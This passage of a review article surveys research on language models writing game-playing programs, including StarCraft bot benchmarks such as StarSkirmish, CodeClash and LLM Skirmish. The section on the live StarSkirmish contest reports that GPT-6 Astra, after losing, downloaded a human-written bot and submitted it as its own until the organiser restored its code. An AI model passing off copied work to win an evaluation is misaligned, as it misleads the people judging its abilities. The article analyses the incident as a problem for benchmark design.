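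*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) suggests why models lose such games. The paper reconstructs the lines of play that models wrote out while reasoning, then tests how well these predict the move each model chose. The planning was myopic, meaning the choices reflected how good the position looked after one move more than what happened later in the line. A search program, by contrast, adds the result of every line to the record of that line's first move. Longer thinking still greatly improved some models' chess moves, so written reasoning can be useful.

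As a control, Lehrach and colleagues matched the search that used Gemini's simulator against a search that used the game's true code. The search with Gemini's simulator drew every game of tic-tac-toe, won 97 of 200 games of Connect Four, and won 67 games and lost 60 in the chess variant. A simulator written by a person would have done just as well in these games. Gemini translated the rules into code correctly, and the strategy came from a search method that people designed.

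In backgammon, however, the search with Gemini's simulator lost 185 of 200 games, according to the researchers' detailed results, although they describe the two searches as similarly good in all five games. The simulator had got 99.93% of test steps right, but it may have been wrong about something rare and important.

### Evaluation functions that models write

The evaluation functions were the only part of Gemini's output that contained advice on how to play well, and they helped in just two of the ten games, bargaining and tic-tac-toe on the larger board. In the tic-tac-toe test, the program and the control both had correct rules, but only the program had an evaluation function. The program won 125 of 200 games, far more than chance would explain. So Gemini could write down useful knowledge about a game it had never seen, but random playouts were usually good enough without it.

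Revising such a function does not always improve it. In *Merge and Conquer* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an evaluation function for a search that played the number puzzle 2048, then rewrote it after seeing the results of ten games. In early trials, the scores rose and then fell rapidly. The researchers added a rollback that kept one of the recent versions every five rounds, with better odds for those with higher scores, and discarded the rest. Ten games is a small sample for a game with so much luck, so Claude may sometimes have been reacting to chance.

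Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, provide the clearest evidence on how good these functions can get. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash write search methods and game-specific knowledge separately for 50 games and improve both through an evolutionary process. Because a very good evaluation function can make a mediocre search look strong, they tested every evaluation function with the same standard search. They then judged each new search method by how much it improved on the standard search when both used the same evaluation function.

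The model-written functions guided search better than small neural networks that the researchers had trained by trial and error, and won nearly all the direct matches. They did badly against programs built for a single game. The system scored 32% to 41% in Othello, at most 10% in Go on a small board and at most 7% in chess against those programs' easiest settings, and lost nearly every game on harder ones. Li and colleagues conclude that search "cannot compensate for missing evaluation knowledge". They didn't have Gemini play directly, so their study doesn't compare its playing with its programming.

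### When a simulator passes every test

Aguilar Martín investigated how a simulator can pass its tests and still lead to lost games. The experiment used Lehrach and colleagues' chess variant, played on a 5 by 5 board, with an added rule that the side with more pieces wins if neither side has captured the enemy general after 100 moves. This rule decides about 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players.

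GPT-5.4-mini received all the rules except this one, and about 40 random games for the tests. Nine of its 20 simulators passed every test. A search that used them scored 34.5% against the same search with the true rules, while an equally strong player would have scored about 50%. When GPT-5.4-mini received the complete rules, all 20 simulators passed, and the search that used them scored 47.1%.

The tests miss the rule whenever it decides none of the recorded games. If a rule decides a share r of random games, the chance that it decides none of N games is (1 − r)ᴺ. With r = 0.0253 and N = 40, this is about 36%. With the five games that Lehrach and colleagues used, it would be 88%, and getting it below 5% would take 117 games.

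Recording more games makes the tests more likely to catch the mistake, but did not help the model correct it. In the runs where the missing rule decided a recorded game, no simulator passed all the tests. Giving the model extra examples of the rule in use didn't help either. Aguilar Martín concludes that the models, at least those in the GPT-5 family, translate the rules they are given and do not work out missing ones from examples. One remedy is to record some games between good players, who reach the situations that matter.

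The model's size matters too. GPT-5-nano failed in all five attempts to write a working simulator for the original chess variant, while GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in four. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (Serapio, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters trained on examples from a set of 30 games. Training made the model better at writing valid simulators, but games with hidden information remained difficult.

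### From board games to armies

Nearly all of these games are small board, card or number games played one move at a time. The chess variant, the largest game in the study by Lehrach and colleagues, has 5,555 possible moves, only a few of which are legal in any position. If a player instead commands ten units at once, each with five possible orders, there are nearly ten million combinations, and 1,000 simulations could try only about one in 10,000 of them. For such a game, Gemini's simulator would need a search designed for many units, such as Ontañón's naïve sampling.

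Evaluation would probably matter more in StarCraft than it did in the ten games. A random playout of Connect Four ends after at most 42 moves and produces a result. A game of StarCraft lasts far longer, and armies that follow random orders may never finish it. The search would have to stop early and score the position with an evaluation function, so a poor function would weaken play more.

The simulator itself is a bigger obstacle. Gemini had complete written rules for every game and still failed at gin rummy. StarCraft has far more rules, and its source code is secret, so any written description will leave something out. Aguilar Martín's simulators passed their tests but lost under those conditions. Churchill and Buro's hand-written combat simulator had a milder version of this problem.

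Fog of war forces players to guess at hidden information, which caused trouble in the card games. Li and colleagues measured how many points a perfect opponent could gain against their programs in Leduc poker, so a lower number is better. The number was 0.91 with the model-written evaluation function and a simple method for guessing hidden cards, but rose to 1.21 when they added a model-written method that drew conclusions from the opponent's bets, because a clever opponent can bet deceptively. A StarCraft player can mislead a scout in much the same way.

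Illegal moves should matter less in TextCraft, where a bad order fails and the game goes on, than in backgammon, where one illegal move could lose the whole game. Even so, a program that checked orders for legality might have helped Claude Haiku 4.5, whose orders often failed.

A model can also write a bot that needs no simulator, as Flash did for the one-player games. Lou and colleagues left two-player games out of that experiment because it is hard for a fixed program to account for an opponent's moves, which often requires search during play. This concern is reasonable for chess but may be less serious in StarCraft, where bots have won competitions for years with mostly fixed strategies and little search.

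## StarCraft bots written by models in one hour

Kai McPheeters's StarSkirmish Bench tests how well language models can write StarCraft bots. Each model has one hour to write a bot, which then plays against established bots written by people. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) reports that the best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of its games against the three strongest of those bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain.

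### What a model has to do in the hour

Each model works as a coding agent and has to turn a skeleton bot that only mines minerals into a complete player in C++. The bot reads the game state and gives orders through BWAPI, the programming interface that StarCraft bots use, which Churchill dates to 2009. Games run on OpenBW, an open-source re-creation of the StarCraft engine.

Every game is Protoss against Protoss on one of three maps, Heartbreak Ridge, Benzene or Destination. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. If neither side has done so after 60 minutes of game time (86,400 frames), the side with the higher score for killing units and destroying buildings wins.

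The model gets the source code of three simple demo bots and two standard libraries: a combat simulator called FAP and a map analyser called BWEM. UAlbertaBot's programmers had to build their own combat simulator. The model still has to write the code that sets the build order, scouts, decides when to attack and retreat, and controls the units in a fight.

The agent can compile its bot, start practice games, and read a summary and transcript of each game along with the bot's log. It has no internet access. When its conversation reaches about 250,000 tokens, the agent software condenses it, so the agent may lose details of earlier games. There is no submission step, so the harness takes whatever is in the bot's folder when the hour ends. An agent that is halfway through a rewrite at that point may be left with a bot that doesn't compile.

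Practice opponents come in five tiers:

| Tier | Opponents |
|---|---|
| S | Stardust, PurpleWave |
| A | BananaBrain, Locutus |
| B | Three mid-ranked human-written bots |
| C | Three mid-ranked human-written bots |
| D | Three demo bots |

A model can practise against the same 13 bots that it plays in the scored games.

### Two versions in three weeks

McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench*, published the first version, v0.1, on 26 September 2026. The second followed on 15 October and changed almost everything except the task:

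| | v0.1 (September) | v0.2 (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 10 | 9 |
| Bots per model | 5 | 5 |
| Agent software | One harness for all models | Each company's own, such as Claude Code or Codex |
| Reasoning setting | High | Highest available |
| Opponents of each bot | 49 other model-written bots, 9 human-written bots, 3 demo bots | 10 human-written bots, 3 demo bots |
| Scored games per bot | 366 | 234 |
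| Score | Based on Elo ratings | Plain win rate |

In v0.1, McPheeters fitted Elo ratings to all the games at once and averaged the ratings of each model's five bots. The Elo formula then gave the average score that a player with this rating, R, should expect against the nine human-written bots and the three demo bots. If G(R) is that average, the model's score was

100 × (G(R) − G(weakest)) / (G(Stardust) − G(weakest)),

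where "weakest" stands for the rating of Four Gate Dragoon, the weakest demo bot. Stardust therefore scored 100 and Four Gate Dragoon scored 0. Suppose Stardust's expected average was 0.90, Four Gate Dragoon's was 0.10 and a model's was 0.70. The model would score 100 × 0.60/0.80 = 75, although it should win only 70% of its games against these bots.

Only 72 of each bot's 366 games were against the human-written bots that the score refers to, and the other 294 were against other model-written bots. A bot that was very good at beating model-written bots could therefore get a high rating, and the formula would credit it with wins against human-written bots that it might not achieve. The early competitions showed that StarCraft results often don't fit a single scale of strength.

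In v0.2, model-written bots no longer play one another. Each bot plays 18 games against each of the 13 fixed opponents, six per map, and the model's score is the average win rate of its five bots. McPheeters can now test a new model without replaying old games, and scores from different months are easier to compare. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, however, since a score of 75 in September could mean a win rate of 70%.

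The ranking changed along with the method. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 practically tied for first place, and both were clearly ahead of the other models except GPT-6 Sol, which was close behind them. In October, Astra was clearly ahead of Opus. Opus may have been better at beating other models' bots than human-written ones, or Astra may have gained more from its company's own software or from the higher reasoning setting. McPheeters changed the opponents, the software and the reasoning setting at once, so it is unclear from the results which mattered. Running one model in both harnesses against the same 13 opponents would isolate the effect of the software.

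### The October ranking

Astra came first in v0.2, clearly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer version of September's Sol. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with scores between 37 and 39, which McPheeters treats as a tie. Meta's Muse Wonder Full came seventh, and the others in the bottom four were Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6.1 Sol was by far the best value, at just over a tenth of Astra's cost per run.

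The scores look higher than the models' results against human-written bots because the three demo bots make up almost a quarter of the games. A bot that always beat these three and lost every other game would score 23 (3/13).

Suppose a hypothetical bot always beats the three demo bots, wins 7% of its games against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, and has an overall score of 50. Its win rates against the 13 opponents must then add up to 13 × 0.50 = 6.5. The demo bots contribute 3 and the top three contribute 3 × 0.07 = 0.21, which leaves 3.29 for Locutus and the six mid-ranked bots. The bot must therefore win 3.29/7 = 47% of its games against those seven. Against all ten human-written bots together, it wins only (3.29 + 0.21)/10 = 35%.

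The same calculation can be applied to the three models tied at 38. If they also beat the demo bots every time, they won between 25% and 28% of their games against the seven bots in between. The lower figure assumes that they won 7% of their games against the top three, and the higher figure that they won none. The bots these models wrote in one hour could therefore sometimes beat a mid-ranked human-written bot, but they usually lost.

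Each opponent is worth about 7.7 points (100/13). A model that found a reliable trick against a single mid-ranked bot could gain several points without writing a generally stronger bot. The win rate against each opponent is therefore more informative than the total.

### How strong the top three are

Astra won about 19 of 270 games (7%). That win rate corresponds to an Elo rating about 450 points below its opponents'.

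That is a wide gap, but many human-written bots have done no better against Stardust. In the 2021 AIIDE contest, the other entries won 4.4% of their games against it. Astra's bots may have done about as well against the best bots of 2026 as an average competition entry did against Stardust in 2021.

The comparison makes Astra look better than it should, though. McPheeters points out that human-written bots compete under harder conditions. All three of the benchmark's maps are for two players, so a bot knows from the start where the enemy base must be. On a map with four starting positions, it has to send scouts to find out. Astra's bots also faced only Protoss opponents, while a Protoss bot in an open contest must also be ready for the game's other two races, Zerg and Terran, which call for different armies and defences.

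The result is still impressive compared with how models play when they give the orders themselves. In Brood War Bench, Swerdlow judged that no model got beyond beginner level, even though Astra won all 18 of its matches at its highest thinking setting. The two benchmarks have no opponents in common, so they can't show how often an Astra-written bot would beat Astra itself. But a bot can react within a fraction of a second, while Astra at that setting acted about once every five seconds.

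### Practice against strong opponents

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots (apparently those in tiers S, A and B), according to McPheeters' records of how each agent spent its hour. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started playing against these bots early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. Muse Wonder Full, Haiku and Luna rarely or never played against them.

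Practice of this kind could plausibly help, because a strong bot exploits each weakness and the agent can see when and how in the transcript. The agent learns little about what to fix from beating a demo bot, which may lose to any early attack. The choice of practice opponent also mattered for GPT-5.6 Luna in TextCraft.

Claude Fable 5.1 is the exception, because it practised almost entirely against weaker bots and still scored 37, level with Opus and close to Gemini. A model can therefore write a fairly good bot without much practice against strong ones.

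The pattern comes from only nine models, and it doesn't prove that practising against strong opponents caused the higher scores. Better programmers may get a working bot sooner and have more of the hour left for testing. They may also be better at choosing what to test, in which case the practice reflects their good judgement but didn't make the bot strong. The top three models started this practice early, which counts against the explanation that models turned to strong opponents only once their bots were good enough to compete.

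McPheeters' data could provide a better test, because each model wrote five bots. If Gemini's runs with more practice against strong opponents did better than its runs with less, differences in ability between models could not be the reason. McPheeters could test this better still with an experiment that gives a random half of the runs access to all five tiers and the other half access only to tiers C and D.

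Even if practice does raise scores, the models may be learning to beat these particular bots. The seven strongest bots account for more than half of the scored games, and v0.2 never tests a model's bot against an opponent it could not practise against. STRATA's tests in Red Alert had the same limitation. McPheeters could fix it here by reserving a few human-written bots for scoring.

### Luck in a single run

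The same model can write bots of quite different quality in separate one-hour attempts. The best and worst of Gemini 4 Argon's five bots were 18 points apart, compared with 9 for Astra and 8 for Opus.

Some of this spread comes from luck. Even if five bots were equally good, the best and worst would typically finish about 5 or 6 points apart after 234 games each. The spread for Astra and Opus is only a little larger, so each model's five bots may have been fairly similar in strength. Gemini's spread is too large for luck alone to explain, so it wrote much better bots in some of its one-hour sessions than in others.

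A comparison based on one run per model would be unreliable, because Gemini could have scored well ahead of Opus or well behind it depending on the run. Even the average of five runs has a typical error of about 3 or 4 points for Gemini, so a difference of one or two points between the three tied models is not meaningful.

The variation also matters to a developer who wants a good bot rather than a fair measurement. They could have Gemini write five bots, test them all and keep the best. The benchmark doesn't reward this because it counts the average. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a developer could make nine attempts for about the price of one Astra run.

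### A weak link with other benchmarks

A model's overall reputation is a poor guide to its StarSkirmish score. The rank correlation with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number, was only 0.26 in v0.2. Astra, the clear winner in StarSkirmish, tied for fourth among the nine models on that index. Sonnet 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full ranked near the top on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, but near the bottom in StarSkirmish.

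In September, McPheeters had reported strong correlations between StarSkirmish and four public coding benchmarks. Two of these, Vals IOI (olympiad programming problems in C++) and WeirdML (unusual machine learning tasks), still matched the StarSkirmish ranking in October. McPheeters suggests that companies may tune their models for the most widely reported benchmarks, so that high scores there no longer reflect general skill, while scores on less popular tests of difficult coding still do.

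That may be true, but nine models are too few to show it. A measured correlation of 0.26 among nine models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. The strong correlations are uncertain for the same reason, and only seven of the nine models had a WeirdML score. The set of models and the agent software also changed between the two versions, and a change in agent software alone can affect a ranking.

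A simpler explanation is that StarSkirmish, unlike most coding tests, requires an agent to decide what is worth building in an hour, find out from lost games what is going wrong, and stop adding features in time to keep the bot working. Olympiad problems have fixed statements and correct answers, so this doesn't explain why they still match the ranking so well, unless skill in C++ is a large part of what both tests measure.

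StarSkirmish could itself become a test that companies train for. McPheeters has partnered with Good Start Labs to offer it as a reinforcement learning environment, in which a model would practise writing StarCraft bots during training. A model trained this way might score much higher, but its score would then be weaker evidence of how well it handles an unfamiliar programming task.

### One hour against years of work

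The obvious objection to the 7% figure is that the comparison is unfair, because the models had one hour, whereas Bruce Nielsen created Stardust in 2020 and StarCraft programmers have had competitions to learn from since 2010. A human expert who started from the same skeleton would probably also lose nearly every game against Stardust after an hour's work.

The objection is correct that StarSkirmish can't show whether people are better than models at programming StarCraft bots, because no person has done the task under the same conditions. But it does not weaken the more limited finding that a bot written by a leading model in one hour is still much weaker than the best human-written ones.

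A model can also do more in an hour than a person can. It reads and writes code many times faster, and it may have learned a great deal about StarCraft bots in training, since the source code of many competition entries is public. The benchmark also supplies two libraries and requires the bot to play only one match-up on three maps. The time limit is strict, but the task is much smaller than the one Nielsen took on.

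Longer runs would show how much the one-hour limit matters. McPheeters wrote in September that the leading models now benefit substantially from working for more than an hour, and announced plans for longer versions, but the October version kept the limit. An earlier McPheeters contest, LLM Skirmish, let models revise their programs over five rounds, but in a different game.

McPheeters could test the effect of the time limit without longer runs by saving each bot every ten minutes and having all the saved versions play the 13 opponents. If the bots were still improving quickly at the end of the hour, more time would probably help a lot. If they had levelled off after 40 minutes, the limit would be a poor explanation for the 7%.

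### The live contest and the copied bot

The best evidence on longer runs comes from a live StarSkirmish contest on 2 October 2026, though the contest also shows why such evidence should be read with caution. Kotzer (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* that Astra and Opus competed against each other and against Pluto, a human-written bot. After struggling for much of the day, Astra downloaded the bot Stardust and used it in place of its own. McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue.

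If nobody had noticed the copying, Stardust's wins would have been credited to Astra. A score in a bot-writing contest is meant to measure what the model can write, so it is only meaningful if the organiser knows where the code came from. The October benchmark prevents such copying by cutting off internet access.

Less obvious copying is harder to rule out. A model may reproduce parts of published bots from its training without downloading anything. In the live contest, restoring the old files removed Stardust's code, but if that code was still in Astra's conversation, Astra could go on using the ideas. Human programmers also borrow, and Steamhammer, for example, is descended from UAlbertaBot. An organiser could check how much a model has borrowed by comparing its finished code with the published source of the leading bots.

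According to Kotzer, McPheeters said a few hours after restoring the code that Astra could beat top-tier bots. Three days later, Europa Press' *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026) reported that Astra had defeated the high-level bots and that only Pluto remained. If these reports are right, Astra achieved far more with extra time than in the benchmark's single hour.

Neither report names the bots that Astra beat or gives the number of games. This matters because even a weak bot wins occasionally. A bot with a 7% chance of winning each game will win at least one of 20 games about 77% of the time. To show that it is stronger than its opponent, a bot would have to win clearly more than half of a long series.

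Pluto seems to have been too strong for Astra's bot. On 4 October, McPheeters asked on social media whether Astra could "avoid going 0 — 1000", and answered no two hours later, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026). He didn't name the opponent in the posts, but Pluto was the only one left. If the same version of Astra's bot lost all 1,000 games, its true chance of winning a game was almost certainly below 0.3%.

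A model-written bot may have beaten some of the leading human-written bots in October 2026, but the published results don't establish this. Testing Astra's final bot from the live contest with the benchmark's method would settle the question. The bot would play 18 games against each of the 13 opponents, with its code open to inspection, and anyone could compare the result with the 7% that Astra's one-hour bots achieved against the top three.

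## Coding tournaments with repeated rounds

In StarSkirmish, a model finishes its bot before the scored games begin. Other contests run in rounds, and after each round the models can read the results, edit their programs and play again. This lets researchers check whether the programs improve from round to round. To improve, a model has to write code that runs, work out why its program lost, and find a better strategy. A final ranking combines these abilities, but some of the data show them separately.

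The most detailed data come from *CodeClash*, which first appeared in November 2025 and then at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

### How a round works

Two models play a tournament of 15 rounds. Each starts with a copy of the same folder, which contains documentation, the game and a simple working bot. In each round's edit phase, each model works on its copy through a command line for at most 30 steps. It can't see the opponent's code, and it keeps nothing from earlier rounds except what it wrote into the folder. In the competition phase, the two programs usually play 1,000 games, and the one that wins more games wins the round. A program that doesn't run loses to one that does. The harness then copies the game logs into both folders before the next round.

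Eight models from 2025 played one another in pairs, with ten tournaments per pair in each of six arenas. The 28 pairs played 1,680 tournaments in total, or 25,200 rounds.

A BattleSnake program steers one snake, and a RoboCode program steers one tank. In Core War, two small programs try to overwrite each other in shared memory. The poker arena uses the engine of a separate card-game contest. Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the best bots in that contest.

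Halite and RobotRumble are the two arenas with many units. In Halite, each piece can stay still or move in one of four directions every turn, so the number of possible joint orders multiplies with each added piece, as in µRTS. A piece that stays gains strength from its square, and when enemies meet, each loses as much strength as the other has. Players therefore have to decide when to grow and when to fight, much as in StarCraft. RobotRumble has no economy. Up to four new robots appear every ten turns, and the side with more robots after 100 turns wins. A robot has five health points and an attack takes one, so five robots attacking together can destroy an enemy in one turn. Attacks also hurt teammates, so crowding robots together carelessly is risky.

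The table gives Elo ratings from *CodeClash*, along with the share of all rounds each model won:

| Model | All six arenas | Halite | RobotRumble | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1408 | 1423 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1522 | 1293 | 67% |
| o3 | 1343 | 1576 | 1309 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1111 | 1361 | 51% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 1185 | 1092 | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1186 | 1044 | 40% |
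| Grok Code Fast 1 | 1004 | 824 | 1016 | 28% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 784 | 1057 | 24% |

The models rank differently in the two arenas with many units, RobotRumble and Halite. Claude Sonnet 4 came second in RobotRumble and sixth in Halite, and its ratings differ by 250 points, far more than the uncertainty of about 50 points in each. A general ability to program armies, if these models have one, explains only part of the results. The programming language may also matter, since Halite accepts only C, C++, OCaml and Rust.

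### Win rates when both sides keep editing

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained ground over the 15 rounds, while GPT-5 started well and then lost some of its lead. Neither trend shows whether the programs got better. One model's win is another's loss, so the average win rate of the eight models can't rise above 50%, however much they all improve. GPT-5's programs may have improved throughout, but more slowly than its opponents'.

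After losing a round, Sonnet 4.5 won the next one less than a third of the time, and o3 won 26% of the time. After five defeats in a row, Sonnet's chance of winning the next round was below 15%, and every other model's was below 10%. The researchers take this as a sign that models can't rethink a strategy once it has failed.

Some of the drop would appear even if losing had no effect on a model, because a model that has just lost is probably facing a strong opponent. Suppose a model wins 95% of rounds against half its opponents and 45% against the other half, or 70% overall. About 92% of its defeats come against the stronger half, so it wins the round after a defeat about 49% of the time (0.92 × 45% + 0.08 × 95%). A more uneven mix of opponents could explain the whole drop.

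The losing side rarely caught up. In most arenas, a model tended to win nearly all the rounds of a tournament or nearly none. In two-player Core War, the winner changed from one round to the next only 18% of the time. But the loser may have learned a good deal from its defeats while the winner, which was also editing its program, stayed ahead. To measure progress, researchers need an opponent that doesn't change, such as an old version of the same program or a bot written by a person.

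### Working code and winning code

The models had little trouble with the mechanics of programming. Between 10% and 16% of their commands failed, and the next command after a failure worked more than 80% of the time. The leading models in 2025 were already good at writing code that runs.

Coding tournaments are still hard for small models. *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model further for BattleSnake and played the trained versions against the original. One version won eight of ten valid rounds, and another won one and lost four. These counts leave out rounds in which all 1,000 games ended the same way, which probably means that a program had broken. If both tournaments ran for the planned 15 rounds, five rounds were left out of the first and ten out of the second.

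A program can also run without errors and still play badly. ProxyWar, a framework from the University of Adelaide, puts models' programs through automated tests and repairs before they compete in game tournaments. Its developers found notable differences between models' scores on ordinary coding benchmarks and how well their programs play. Such a gap can arise in Halite, where a bot that never moves its pieces would pass a simple test for illegal orders but gain no territory.

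### Finding out why a bot lost

CodeClash's logs cover hundreds or thousands of games, and in several arenas they record the games turn by turn, but most models learned little from them. Many read only the first lines of a file or calculated the win rate for the last round. A programmer can see from a low win rate that something is wrong, but not what to change.

To measure this, the researchers had GPT-5 read the record of each edit phase. It judged whether anything the model had seen could justify its edits, whether the model made unsupported claims about why it had lost, and whether it tested its changes. Three of the researchers also judged 100 records, and GPT-5 agreed with their majority verdict 88% to 94% of the time, depending on the question.

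Every model except the two Claude models made edits without such a justification in more than 65% of rounds, and o3 did so in almost 80%. Sonnet 4.5 gave unsupported reasons for a defeat in more than 17% of rounds overall and in 46% of BattleSnake rounds. Typically, an agent read the opening of one log and named a cause, although the deciding moment came much later. Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds and GPT-5 in 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did so in only about one round in five, although their instructions suggested test games.

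The models were clearly weak at diagnosis, but it's uncertain how many games they lost because of it. o3 had the least support for its edits, yet it came third overall and first in Halite. A model can make a good edit without evidence from the logs if it already knows how such games are usually won, or if it spots a flaw by reasoning about the code. o3 also changed only about 51 lines per round, while the Claude models usually changed more than 400, so each of its untested edits was less likely to break something.

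Giving a model a correct explanation of each defeat, and leaving everything else as it was, would test whether poor diagnosis is holding it back. If it still didn't win many more rounds, the harder problem would be thinking of a better strategy.

### Folders full of old scripts

Because the models kept no memory between rounds, the instructions encouraged them to leave notes and tools for later. Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament on average and never reused 18 of them after the round in which it wrote them. GPT-5 averaged 21 files and o3 fewer than five. After one BattleSnake tournament, Sonnet's folder held 52 files, including 13 whose names began with "analyze_". Most of those 13 did the same job on different logs.

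The researchers describe this as a failure to maintain the code, but there is little sign that the clutter made the bots worse, since the model with the most clutter came first overall. The bots were small, and 15 rounds may be too few for the disorder to do harm. The loss of memory must have contributed to the clutter, because a model that doesn't remember writing a script has to find it and read it before reusing it.

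For newer models, the best evidence on code decay comes from outside games. A leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* tracks how well models' code holds up over 196 checkpoints in 36 programming problems. GPT-6 Astra met the strictest standard at 16% of the checkpoints and Claude Opus 5.5 at 14%, so leading models still have difficulty building on their own earlier work. Astra's score for bloated code was 0.56 at its extra-high effort setting and 0.70 at medium. This suggests that more thinking may keep the code leaner, but the two runs also used different versions of the agent software.

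### Five rounds of a real-time game

LLM Skirmish, from February 2026, is closer to StarCraft than anything in CodeClash. It uses a version of Screeps, a real-time strategy game that people play by writing JavaScript. Each side starts with one fighter, three workers and a building that can produce units. A player wins by destroying the enemy's building. If nobody has done so after 2,000 frames, the player with the higher score wins. Programs may compute for up to one second per frame, compared with 55 milliseconds for StarCraft bots in 2011.

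Five models each wrote a script, played one match against each of the others, and could then study the results and change their scripts. A tournament had five such rounds. The standings cover five tournaments, so each model played 100 matches:

| Model | Wins | Elo rating | Change in script quality from round 1 to round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85 | 1778 | +20 points |
| GPT 5.2 | 68 | 1625 | +7 points |
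| Grok 4.1 Fast | 39 | 1427 | +6 points |
| GLM 4.7 | 32 | 1372 | +16 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26 | 1297 | Large fall |

The last column measures progress much better than CodeClash's win rates do. The five tournaments produced 125 scripts, and McPheeters, who ran the contest, simulated a match between every pair, 7,750 in all. A script's quality is its win rate in these matches. Since early and late scripts faced practically the same opponents, a model's later scripts could score higher even if all its rivals had improved too.

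Four of the five models improved by this measure, but each average comes from only five scripts, and the scripts varied widely. Grok's had win rates from 6.5% to 75%. If a model's scripts typically lie about 20 points from their average, the difference between two averages of five has a typical error of nearly 13 points, so gains of six or seven points could easily be luck. Opus's gain of 20 points is more convincing and has a plausible explanation. In the first round, Opus spent too much on its economy, which left it open to attacks from GPT 5.2. It was already dominant by the second round. Its favourite strategy was to fire from a distance while stepping back, like the Kiter script in StarCraft.

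More rounds of revision sometimes made the scripts worse. One of GPT 5.2's second-round scripts won 89% of its simulated matches, while a fifth-round script with 39 helper functions finished in the bottom tenth.

Gemini 3 Pro is the extreme case. Its scripts won about 70% of their simulated matches in the first round, more than any other model's, but averaged 15% in rounds 2 to 5. The first-round scripts followed a simple plan of building cheap fighters and attacking at once, and were only about a quarter as long as those of Opus and GPT 5.2. LLM Skirmish's note under the standings attributes the drop to rounds 4 and 5, but it must have begun in round 2. Winning 70% of matches in that round would have made the four-round average at least 17.5%, even with no wins in the other three.

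Gemini chose a good strategy at the start and then abandoned or ruined it. McPheeters suspects "context rot", meaning that a model performs worse as its input gets longer. Gemini loaded more of the previous round's results than any other model before submitting its new script. The agent software, OpenCode, may also have suited Gemini badly. Whatever the cause, Gemini's results suggest that finding a good first strategy and revising it usefully are separate skills.

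An experimenter could test the first explanation by giving Gemini a half-page summary instead of the full results. The harness could also have prevented most of the collapse by keeping the old script whenever the new one lost to it in test games. The 2048 experiment with Claude used a rollback for a similar reason.

### Learning from the opponent's code

*CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) is a programming contest with four rounds. From the second round on, each agent receives every participant's previous program as well as the game logs, so it no longer has to guess its opponents' strategies from the logs. The games are Gomoku (five in a row), chess, bridge and Texas Hold'em. None of them has armies, but the scoring would work equally well for games that do.

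CATArena measures a model's initial programming skill by how well its first-round program does against the others from that round. A separate measure of learning, "counter-adaptation", is the score of a model's new program against the rivals' previous programs, minus the score of its previous program against the same opponents. If the previous program scored 0.40 and the new one scores 0.55, counter-adaptation is 0.15. But if the rivals have also improved, the new program may still score only 0.40 against their latest versions, and an ordinary chart of win rates would show no progress.

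Another measure is the correlation between the round number and the average score of each version of a model's program against the model's other versions. A correlation of 1 means the scores rose in a straight line. The measure shows the direction of change but not its size. Four versions that scored 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 would have a correlation of about 0.95, although the last is barely better than the first.

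Fu and colleagues also change the rules of each game, such as by shuffling the starting positions in chess, to test how well models write code for games they are less likely to have memorised. They also have models choose moves directly as a further control. They conclude that writing a strategy as code is a fundamentally different task from the reasoning that other game benchmarks test. This agrees with the comparisons in which the same model was much better as a programmer than as a player.

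However, improvement is harder to interpret when all the agents can see each other's code. A weak agent can catch up by copying the best program from the previous round, which is a sensible way to win but doesn't require understanding why the program is good. Comparing the agent's new code with its rivals' old code would show how much of the gain came from copying.

Three models in a *CodeClash* experiment played tournaments in which each could read its opponent's program from the previous round, but this didn't clearly help them. *CodeClash* names the game as Core War in its main text and as Halite in its appendix. Halite fits the models' usual ratings much better.

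| Model | Rounds in which it looked at the opponent's code | Rounds won | Change from the usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 points |

The model that looked the least gained the most, but this doesn't show that looking is harmful. Chance could produce changes of this size, because each model played only 20 of these tournaments and the rounds within a tournament tended to go the same way. The opponent also received the same help, which partly hid any real benefit.

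*RevengeBench* (2026) avoids that problem by keeping the opponent fixed. A coding agent has five rounds to find a counter-strategy. In one condition it knows only the rules and the results of its games. In another it also receives a reconstruction of the opponent's program, and in a third it receives the actual program. If an agent did no better with the actual program than without it, the main obstacle would probably not be working out the opponent's strategy, because the program fully describes how the opponent plays.

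### A bot that never lost

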